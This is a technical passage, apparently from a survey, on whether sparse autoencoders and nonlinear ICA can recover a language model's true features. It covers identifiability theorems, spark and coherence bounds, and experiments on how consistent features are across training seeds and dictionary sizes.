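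Hyvärinen and colleagues assume that the sources are independent *given* $u$, and that $u$ changes the distribution of each one:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, u)$$

Here $q_i$ is the log-density of source $i$ given the value $u$ of the auxiliary variable. The sources may still be dependent overall. For example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both rise with age, but they could be independent among children of the same age.

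A linear example, with $u$ as the time period, shows why $u$ helps. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first period, and variances 4 and 1 in the second. In the first period, rotating them by 45 degrees gives components that are still independent, so the rotation can't be detected. In the second, the same rotation gives components with a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. To go undetected, a false solution has to give independent components for every value of $u$.

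For nonlinear mixtures the two stretches are not enough, and the theorem needs a *variability condition*. At a point $z$, take the slope $q_i'$ and the curvature $q_i''$ of each source's log-density with respect to $z_i$, and stack them into a vector of $2n$ numbers:

$$w(z, u) = (q_1', \dots, q_n',\; q_1'', \dots, q_n'')$$

The condition is that, for every $z$, there are $2n + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{2n}$ for which the $2n$ differences $w(z, u_j) - w(z, u_0)$ are linearly independent. Ten sources therefore require at least 21 values of $u$. The condition fails if $u$ leaves any source unaffected, because two entries of every difference are then zero. It also fails if $u$ changes all the sources in the same way.

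Under this condition, each learned coordinate in any solution that fits the data must depend on only one source. To prove this, let $y$ be the learned coordinates, and let $v(y)$ be the true sources written as a function of them.

1. Because the learned coordinates fit the data for every $u$, they satisfy $\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(y), u) - c(y)$. Each $\psi_i$ is a learned function of one coordinate and $u$, and $c(y)$ collects the terms that do not involve $u$.
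2. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different coordinates, $y_j$ and $y_k$. The left side vanishes, because each of its terms contains only one coordinate. What remains is

$$\sum_{i}\left[ q_i''\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'\, \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\, \partial y_k} \right] = \frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial y_j\, \partial y_k}$$

3. Fix $y$ and write this equation for each of the $2n + 1$ values of $u$. Only $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ change from one equation to the next. Subtracting the equation for $u_0$ from the others removes the right side and leaves $2n$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, namely the products of first derivatives and the mixed second derivatives.
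4. By the variability condition, the only solution is that all the unknowns are zero. Hence $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} = 0$ for every pair, so no true source can respond to two learned coordinates at the same point.
5. Since $v$ is smooth and invertible, each source responds to exactly one coordinate, and to the same one everywhere.

The learned coordinates therefore match the sources up to permutation and component-wise transforms. The stretch-and-rotate trick fails because its stretching step depends on the distribution of the sources, which now changes with $u$.

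Hyvärinen and colleagues find such coordinates by training a classifier to distinguish real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs with $u$ shuffled. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's hidden units compute the sources. They tested the method on 65,536 data points generated by mixing five artificial sources with a random three-layer network. It recovered the sources about as well as an earlier method designed for time series. Khemakhem and colleagues instead fit a VAE whose distribution over codes depends on $u$, which lets them estimate the model by approximate maximum likelihood.

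The condition fails if $u$ changes only the variance of Gaussian sources, because slope and curvature then keep a fixed ratio. In that case the data determine only the squares of the sources, up to a linear map that linear ICA may be able to undo. $u$ must also add information that is not already in $x$. Suppose $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $u = x_1$. Then $u$ and $z_2$ together determine $z_1 = u - z_2$, so the sources are dependent given $u$ and the theorem no longer applies. For the same reason, using a function of the activations as $u$ would not make their features identifiable.

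### Doing without labels

Several results from 2026 replace the recorded labels with assumptions about shape. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, treats the hidden variables as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, so that each cluster acts like a value of $u$ that nobody wrote down. The generating function is piecewise affine: it divides the space into regions and applies a different affine rule in each, as networks with ReLU units do. Wu's three conditions all remove symmetries that would let a false solution through:

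- No affine change of coordinates may map the mixture of clusters onto itself. Two identical round clusters of equal weight fail this, since we could exchange them without changing anything.
- Every affine rule must have a boundary in the data across which it alone switches on or off.
- No two combinations of a cluster and a rule may produce the same Gaussian in the data.

The data then determine the hidden variables' distribution and the generating function up to a single affine map, without any independence assumption. If the coordinates are also independent within each cluster, the only remaining ambiguity is permutation, scaling and a shift. Two clusters are generically enough, while the labelled methods need more than $2d$ label values for $d$ Gaussian variables. Wu describes this as exchanging one set of assumptions for another. The result helps only when the data consist of Gaussian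 clusters.

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, instead use kinks in the density of the hidden variables, such as the sharp peak at the centre of a Laplace distribution. If the generating function is real analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near every point), an alternative solution cannot remove kinks or create new ones, so it must map kinks to kinks. It can therefore differ from the true solution only by reordering the variables, flipping their signs or shifting them. Manring and Huang warn, however, that on a bounded range a flexible network can approximate the excluded solutions arbitrarily closely, so a model may be identifiable in theory but not in practice.

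Functional orthogonality needs almost no statistical assumptions. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define concepts by their effects on the observation. At every point, changing one concept must move the observation at right angles to the movement that any other concept causes. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by Cartesian coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions meet this requirement, since moving away from the centre is perpendicular to moving around it. They therefore also require that all combinations of values be possible. On a rectangular field, any $x$ can occur with any $y$, but the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, so only the Cartesian description meets both requirements.

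With a further technical condition on how the effects may vary together, they prove that even dependent concepts can be recovered up to permutation and component-wise transforms. This result is better described as a way around the impossibility results than as the challenge they call it, because it restricts the generating function, whereas the theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows any. The proof also assumes far fewer concepts than observed dimensions, and whether meaningful concepts have orthogonal effects has to be tested empirically.

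### Concept modulation models

Many of the results that use labels share a structure, which Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Concept Modulation Models*. An observed *attribute* $a$, such as the language of a text or the drug given to a cell, selects a *modulator*. The modulator sets the distribution of the hidden concepts $c$, and the concepts generate the observation $x$. Nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable is a special case.

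Suppose two such models agree on the data for every attribute observed. Under mild conditions, Yi and colleagues show that some invertible map $\tau$ then turns one model's concepts into the other's. To find out which maps are possible, they compare each attribute with a reference attribute $a_0$ through the *attribute potential*

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$$

Anything that all attributes share cancels, leaving only what varies with the attribute. The map $\tau$ must preserve these potentials, and the new generating function must stay within the class the researcher allows. If every map that meets both conditions is harmless, such as a permutation with component-wise transforms, the concepts are identifiable up to such maps.

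In their running example, $p(c \mid a)$ is proportional to $q(c)\, e^{\langle f(a), c\rangle}$, where $f(a)$ is the modulator. The potential is then a linear function of $c$ plus a constant. If the modulators vary in enough directions, a map that takes linear functions to linear functions must be affine. The potentials alone therefore determine the concepts only up to an arbitrary affine mixture, and separating individual concepts requires a further assumption about $q$ or the generating function.

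The same potentials show when agreement extends to combinations of attributes that nobody has observed. Suppose two models agree on ordinary English, legal English and ordinary French. If the effects of language and topic on the modulator add up, the potential for changing from ordinary English to legal French is the sum of the potentials for changing the language and the topic separately, so the models must also agree on legal French. The models may disagree there if language and topic interact.

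### Are a language model's concepts independent, and are there too many?

The concepts in language models are not independent. Legal vocabulary goes with formal tone, even among texts in a single language from a single source, so recording each text's language and source would not make the concepts conditionally independent. This is a valid objection to applying the original ICA theorems to language models. It is a much weaker objection to applying the later work, because Wu proves recovery for dependent variables, and so do Simon and colleagues.

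Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, also allow any dependence, and they have language models specifically in mind. They try to recover only $n$ chosen concepts rather than everything that generated the data. They assume that each concept is a direction in some hidden space, so that all observations with the same degree of "red", for instance, lie on one flat slice. The function from that space to the data can be any injective differentiable one. The researcher collects a base data set and others that favour particular concepts, such as images filtered for dark red objects. Given $n + 2$ sufficiently varied data sets, the value of each chosen concept is identifiable up to permutation, scale and shift, however many other variables there are.

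So the method locates concepts that someone has already named and gathered data for. An SAE is supposed to find features nobody thought to look for, and the theorem offers no guarantee for those.

The number of concepts is the harder problem. Rajendran and colleagues require the chosen concepts to be linearly independent, so in the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M they could treat at most 768 together, while the SAE described earlier has 4,096 atoms. Manring and Huang say that their theory does not allow more hidden variables than observed dimensions and therefore excludes SAEs. No continuous function can recover 4,096 freely varying coefficients from 768 numbers, so recovery is possible only if the coefficients are constrained, for example because all but a few are zero on any one input. The theory of sparse dictionaries starts from that assumption.

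## The case that features can be recovered: results on sparse dictionaries

When a dictionary has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation exactly. Most of them use many atoms, so requiring a sparse code may leave only one. Recovering the true features this way requires that each activation have only one sparse code when the dictionary is known, and that the activations determine the dictionary itself.

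### Unique codes when the dictionary is known

In the earlier example with three atoms in two dimensions, the activation (2.6, 0.8) equalled both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $2.6d_1 + 0.8d_3$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$-0.6\,d_1 + d_2 - 0.8\,d_3 = 0$$

so the three atoms are linearly dependent. The same happens whenever two codes $z$ and $z'$ rebuild one activation, because then $D(z - z') = 0$. If each code uses at most $k$ atoms, the dependence involves at most $2k$. Hence, if every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, no activation has two codes of $k$ atoms or fewer.

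In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) coined the term *spark* for the size of a dictionary's smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. A code with fewer than spark/2 atoms is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest code for its activation. The three-atom example has a spark of 3, so this guarantee covers only codes with a single atom.

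The spark can be much larger. Its maximum is $d + 1$, because any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, and random atoms reach this maximum with probability 1. For random atoms in 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 atoms is therefore unique. The SAEs described so far use between 40 and 256 atoms per input.

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary, because that would require searching through subsets of its atoms. Three atoms are also enough to make the spark low. If the atom for "red triangle" were an exact combination of the atoms for "red" and "triangle", the spark would be at most 3, whatever the other atoms were.

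### What coherence guarantees

An easier quantity to compute is the *mutual coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. It limits the spark from below. Suppose that $p$ atoms of length 1 are dependent, and let $d_1$ be the one with the largest coefficient. We can then write $d_1$ as a sum of the other $p - 1$ atoms with coefficients no larger than 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_1$ gives $1 \le (p-1)\mu$, so $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. A code is therefore unique if

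$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

How small can $\mu$ be? With $n$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least the *Welch bound*:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{16384 - 768}{768 \times 16383}} \approx 0.035$$

Even for a perfectly arranged dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the guarantee thus holds only up to $k = 14$, while SAEs often use 32 to 64 atoms per input. The guarantee is weaker for real dictionaries. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.2, which reduces the guarantee to $k = 2$. A single pair with a cosine of 0.9 reduces it to $k = 1$.

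Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. The coherence condition is stricter than the spark condition, but Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove that two practical algorithms find the sparsest code whenever it holds. One adds atoms greedily, and the other minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

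The condition is also much stricter than necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both algorithms on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for codes with one active atom, but both algorithms recovered the true codes with up to 26 active atoms. So an SAE with $k = 40$ may well have unique codes, but coherence cannot establish that.

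### Noise and restricted isometry

The spark depends only on whether atoms are exactly linearly dependent. Two atoms of length 1 that are about 0.6 degrees apart are linearly independent, but the activations produced by one unit of either differ by only 0.01. If an SAE reconstructs activations to within 0.02, both codes are acceptable, although they use different features. No SAE reconstructs its activations perfectly, so a large spark alone does little to rule out this ambiguity. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that finding sparse codes must in general be unstable under noise, and shows that it becomes stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

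The *restricted isometry property* is one way to define that structure. A dictionary has it at level $k$, with constant $\delta_k$, if every code $z$ with at most $k$ active atoms satisfies

$$(1-\delta_k)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_k)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

In other words, the decoder nearly preserves the length of sparse codes. To see why this helps, suppose that two codes of at most $k$ atoms both rebuild an activation to within $\epsilon$. Their difference $h$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $Dh$ has length at most $2\epsilon$. So

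$$\lVert h\rVert^2 \le \frac{4\epsilon^2}{1-\delta_{2k}}$$

and the two codes must be close if $\delta_{2k}$ is well below 1. For atoms of length 1, $\delta_{2k}$ is at most $(2k-1)\mu$, and substituting this gives the stability theorem that Bruckstein and colleagues state in terms of coherence. With the ideal $\mu$ of 0.035, codes with 10 active atoms can differ by at most 3.5 times $\epsilon$, and codes with 14 by at most 9 times.

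Restricted isometry can hold at values of $k$ for which the coherence bound says nothing. But verifying it directly means checking every set of $2k$ atoms, and one pair of near-duplicates spoils it. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 force $\delta_2$ up to at least 0.9, because the code (1, −1) has squared length 2 and its output only 0.2. (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello build a training method on an approximate version of the property.)

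### When the data determine the dictionary

Nobody hands an SAE the right dictionary, so unique codes are only half of what we need. In 2015 Hillar and Sommer proved that sparse data can determine the dictionary as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, restate the theorem as follows. For $n$ atoms and codes with at most $k$ active, there is a set of

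$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

codes such that, if two dictionaries both have a spark above $2k$ and both rebuild the resulting activations exactly with $k$-sparse codes, the dictionaries are identical up to permutation and scaling.

A pigeonhole argument explains the number:

1. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ atoms. For each choice, take $k\binom{n}{k}$ activations built from those atoms, such that any $k$ of the activations are linearly independent.
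2. The second dictionary also offers only $\binom{n}{k}$ choices of atoms. At least $k$ of those activations must therefore share a choice in the second dictionary.
3. These $k$ activations span the same $k$-dimensional subspace as the atoms in both dictionaries, so every subspace spanned by $k$ atoms of the first dictionary is also spanned by $k$ atoms of the second.
4. Two such subspaces that have exactly one atom in common intersect only along that atom's line. The second dictionary must contain an atom on the same line.

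The last step separates single features. It works because each atom appears in different combinations, so the data must include every combination of $k$ atoms many times. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size of 940,800 activations for 16 atoms with 3 active, and about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 atoms with 20 active, while Song and colleagues train on 500 million tokens. Much smaller samples may be enough, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

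### Applying the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. The codes must be exactly $k$-sparse, which TopK ensures. Reconstruction must be perfect or nearly perfect on data that include the set of codes in the theorem. The encoder $E$ must also recover any sparse code $z$ from the activation $Dz$, so that $E(Dz) = z$.

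This *round-trip* condition implies the required spark. If two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, but it returns only one code per activation.

The condition cannot hold exactly, however, once $k$ is at least 2 and there are more atoms than dimensions. Before it selects the largest entries, a standard encoder only multiplies by $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias. For the encoder to return the correct coefficient for atom $i$ whichever atoms accompany it, row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ must have an inner product of 1 with $d_i$ and 0 with every other atom. Then $W_{\text{enc}}D$ would be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But the rank of $W_{\text{enc}}D$ is at most $d$, which is smaller than $n$. The encoder therefore cannot recover all the codes, even if the dictionary has a large spark, as random directions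 do.

So the theorem can describe real SAEs only approximately, and it doesn't bound how much two dictionaries can differ when its conditions hold approximately. In their 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues claimed that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites and that this explains its consistency. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously present agreement between runs on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

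### Right dictionary, wrong code

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can misreport which features are present even when it has learned every true direction. They study a simple model in which true features $u$ produce the activation $x = Wu$, and each feature is active independently with the same probability. Features that share dimensions point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, arrangements that *Toy Models of Superposition* observed in small networks. Their SAE has no bias and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that the true directions minimise its reconstruction loss, so its code is $\sigma(W^\top W u)$.

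In one of their examples, the first feature points along (1, 0), and the second and third point in opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the true amounts are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the second and third features mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it makes the second feature look weaker than the first, when it is actually the strongest, and it sets the third to zero. No method could tell from this activation alone which amounts are the true ones, because both sets produce the same vector.

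Their other example has three directions 120 degrees apart and true amounts of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this loss is again unavoidable, since equal amounts of all three directions cancel. But the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly, and the SAE doesn't find it because its encoder computes each coefficient in one step, without accounting for which other atoms are active. Researchers call the difference between such one-step codes and the best possible codes the *amortisation gap*.

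Both problems disappear as features become extremely rare. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit, where almost every input has at most one active feature, the SAE recovers the features fully. If the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as features, the solution is unique up to reordering. Language-model SAEs are far from this limit because they use dozens of atoms per token. For the general case, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction loss to coordinates that mix more features, and report that this makes the learned features easier to interpret.

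### An algorithm with a recovery proof

Results about the best solution do not show whether training finds it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with what they describe as the first SAE training algorithm with a proof of recovery. They model each activation as a sum of at most $s$ true features in non-negative amounts. For example, a model predicting the word "burglary" might combine a feature for muddy footprints with one for a broken window. Their standard of recovery, ε-identifiability, is looser than recovery up to permutation and scaling because it allows a small error and lets one true feature split into several learned ones.

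The algorithm, *bias adaptation*, gives each atom's encoder an adjustable bias. Training lowers the bias of atoms that fire too often and raises the bias of atoms that hardly ever fire. This controls sparsity without a penalty term or a fixed $k$, and it keeps atoms from dying. The proof requires data that follow the model and a very wide SAE, which makes it likely that some atom starts out somewhat aligned with each true feature. Chen and colleagues use a modified version, which assigns atoms to groups, on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it learns more consistent features than the methods they compared it with, but the proof concerns the simpler algorithm on artificial data.

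They also rate L1-penalised SAEs as consistent across runs and TopK SAEs as inconsistent. Song and colleagues measured the opposite.

### Consistency as a first requirement

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, mainly for practical reasons. If each run yields different features, people have to label them again every time, and nobody can replicate a circuit (a set of features that act on one another) found in someone else's SAE. Researchers who target a feature to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assume that the feature is well defined. Consistency matters most when someone trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features, because outsiders cannot check those features against the data. In *Understanding Language Models 2*, Song proposes finding stable features first, then studying the relations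 between them, and only then testing those relations by intervening.

One objection is that a feature can be useful even if it never appears in another run. Song and colleagues accept this for exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety. Another objection is that researchers should care more about circuits than single features. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is suspect if its features change from run to run. They also acknowledge a risk in their proposal. Features for minority groups or low-resource languages are active less often, so they may be less consistent, and researchers who filter by consistency could overlook them.

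### Does agreement between runs track the truth?

On artificial data we can compare learned atoms with the true ones. Song and colleagues do this with PW-MCC, the matching score they also use between runs, and call the result GT-MCC (for "ground truth"). Their simplest test has 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and SAEs with 16 atoms. A generic dictionary in 8 dimensions has a spark of 9, so codes with 3 atoms are unique. TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 with 50,000 data points, far fewer than the theorem requires. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63, little better than random directions would score in so few dimensions. For both types, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features during training.

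This is good evidence for PW-MCC as a proxy when the SAE has the right number of atoms. PW-MCC understates recovery when the SAE has too many, as in the test with 160 atoms for 80 features, and is hard to interpret when the SAE has too few. In a test with 80 atoms for 800 features in 20 dimensions, GT-MCC was 0.74 and PW-MCC was 0.62, but random directions would score about 0.67 on GT-MCC and a little over 0.5 on PW-MCC.

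Song and colleagues also suggest using PW-MCC to choose $k$, because recovery in another test peaked when $k$ equalled the true number of active features. That test had 8 active features in 8 dimensions, where almost any 8 atoms can rebuild any activation, so the spark theorem cannot explain the peak.

### Agreement on language models

For real activations, Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and three seeds, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 atoms and two seeds. The average PW-MCC was:

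| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated (decides separately whether and how strongly a feature fires) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries of increasing size) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal (a penalty that gradually approaches a count of active features) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

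TopK's PW-MCC of about 0.80 holds on both models, far above the chance level of less than 0.2. It is also close to a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each SAE type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M that was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, so someone who chooses a larger $k$ for better reconstruction should expect less agreement. JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 to 0.74 shows that a ranking of SAE types on one model may not carry over to another.

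An average of 0.82 measures how similar the matched features are, not what share of features recur. In one pair of TopK runs on Pythia-160M, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, while 1,320 had less than 0.34 and so barely matched. Frequency accounts for some of the spread. The 127 rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.84 for the 10,013 in the middle of the frequency range and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent.

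Matched pairs with higher cosines also had more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from the ten texts that activated it most, then rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average covers 20 pairs, and features with similar descriptions may still affect the network differently.

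These are much more favourable results than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found an overlap as low as 30%.

### Which assumptions a real network meets

The most plausible assumption is that the spark is large enough for unique codes, since exact linear dependence among a few dozen learned atoms would be a coincidence. Stability under noise is less likely, because related features, such as a general concept and its special cases, tend to have similar directions, and a few such pairs are enough to violate both the coherence and the restricted isometry conditions. However, this makes the codes ambiguous mainly where the similar atoms are involved, and other features may still be well determined.

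We don't yet know whether activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Every SAE leaves some reconstruction error, which could be harmless noise or structure that such sums cannot express. Even if activations are sparse sums, the number of active features probably varies from token to token, while TopK fixes it. The number of true features is also unknown. Song and colleagues expect SAEs for language models to have far fewer atoms than the network has features, in which case two runs could recover different subsets of the features.

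The requirement that features occur in varied combinations is the hardest to meet. Features in text occur in groups, such as legal terms with a formal tone, or closing brackets with code. If two features always occur together, no amount of data allows sparsity to separate them, because the step of the proof that isolates a single line requires examples in which one occurs without the other. In Song and colleagues' largest artificial data set, 400,000 features are divided into clusters of 8, and each data point activates all 8 features of one cluster, so sparsity can identify at most the eight-dimensional subspace they span. On real text, we cannot check which combinations occur without already knowing the true features.

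## The case that a learned dictionary is one useful description among many

True features are appealing partly because a complete list of them could support safety claims. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants researchers to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". That claim covers every input, including those nobody has tried, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance on a data set. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to address all of a model's behavior by enumerating over a complete set of features. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

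Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAE features are not canonical, and Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion by retraining SAEs with new seeds. On this view, a dictionary is one of many useful descriptions of the activations, and researchers should choose a dictionary that suits their purpose.

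Olah's proposal depends more on a dictionary being complete than on it being unique. A researcher could run the check with either of two different dictionaries if each captured everything, but the check will miss anything a dictionary leaves out.

### Training again with another seed

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the output of the sixth MLP (a feedforward block) of Pythia-160M. Each run used 8 billion tokens, and the runs differed only in their initial weights. Two runs shared 42% of their features, where a feature counted as shared only when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed. An earlier EleutherAI post gives 53% for what appears to be the same set-up. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figure was only 30%.

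They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, another small language model. On Pythia, the overlap fell when they added atoms or let more atoms be active per input, and rose with longer training. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

About 58% of atoms had no match in one other run with a different seed, and 35% had none in any of eight other runs. If every atom had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight, so atoms must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. Atoms that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs and those that fired least often in only one, although some unmatched atoms fired more often than atoms found in all nine.

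The type of SAE mattered too. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had also found ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 to be similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues later measured the same difference between ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2. With about 60 active features per input, 0.3% of ReLU features and 9.8% of TopK features were unstable, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, against 89% for TopK). Song and colleagues, however, found TopK SAEs more stable than ReLU SAEs, and nobody has yet explained the conflict.

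Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local optima where training can stop. They add that TopK may make this worse because it switches atoms on and off abruptly. Longer training does not remove the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

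### Whether the unshared features mean anything

To see whether people could interpret the unshared features, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each feature from 40 examples. They then tested whether the model could use the description to distinguish 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

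One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. The match's description, which was vague and referred to characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its large gap, so it shows that a run can lack an interpretable feature but doesn't show how often this happens. A good score also doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can score highly.

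A run that lacks an atom for court citations may still represent the same information through several other atoms. Comparing seeds therefore cannot show whether a dictionary is complete. Researchers have to test completeness by checking whether adding an atom improves the reconstruction.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call this *feature splitting* in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. With 512 atoms, one feature fired on all text in base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 atoms, there were three such features. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 atoms, there were many more base64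 features.

These finer features reflect real differences in the model's predictions. The digit feature, for instance, gives much less weight to another digit coming next. The model reads text in chunks, and two adjacent digits normally form a single chunk, so a digit in its own chunk is probably followed by something else.

A dictionary might represent base64 with one feature, three or dozens, depending on its size. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set more coarsely. But they found that features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the features from different dictionary sizes do not form a simple tree from general to specific.

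### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. Their method, *stitching*, moves atoms from one SAE to another:

1. Add one atom from the larger SAE, with its encoder, to the smaller SAE.
2. If the reconstruction error falls, the atom supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call such an atom *novel*.
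3. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In this case, they swap the atom and its close relatives for the similar atoms in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination of atoms would take too long, so they classify each atom in the larger SAE by its cosine similarity to the closest atom in the smaller one. On GPT-2, adding atoms with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest, and adding them all reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%.

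One of the novel atoms fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest atoms in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this atom was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smallest SAE was therefore losing information about the phrase, not just representing it in broader terms.

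Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching with two SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms. The larger one again had novel atoms, but the cosine similarity that best separated them from its other atoms was 0.4 instead of 0.7, so a threshold chosen on one network may misclassify atoms on another.

In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs of the *same* size, 94% of atoms had a match above 0.7. This supports the view that a dictionary is one useful description among many more strongly than seed instability alone could. Even if a type of SAE returns nearly the same features every time, those features still depend on the dictionary's size, which the data do not determine.

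### Taking atoms apart

Some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in a smaller one, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six atoms can learn one for each colour and shape and use two per input, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine atoms can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per input.

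Training for sparsity favors a single "blue square" atom over separate atoms for "blue" and "square". If the two features are orthogonal unit vectors, each present with magnitude 1, their separate coefficients add up to 2. A single unit-length atom halfway between them needs a coefficient of only 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty by 29% with no loss of accuracy. In a TopK SAE, the combined atom takes up one of the k active slots instead of two, leaving a slot for another feature. A larger SAE can therefore have a lower loss even though its atoms match the network's features less closely.

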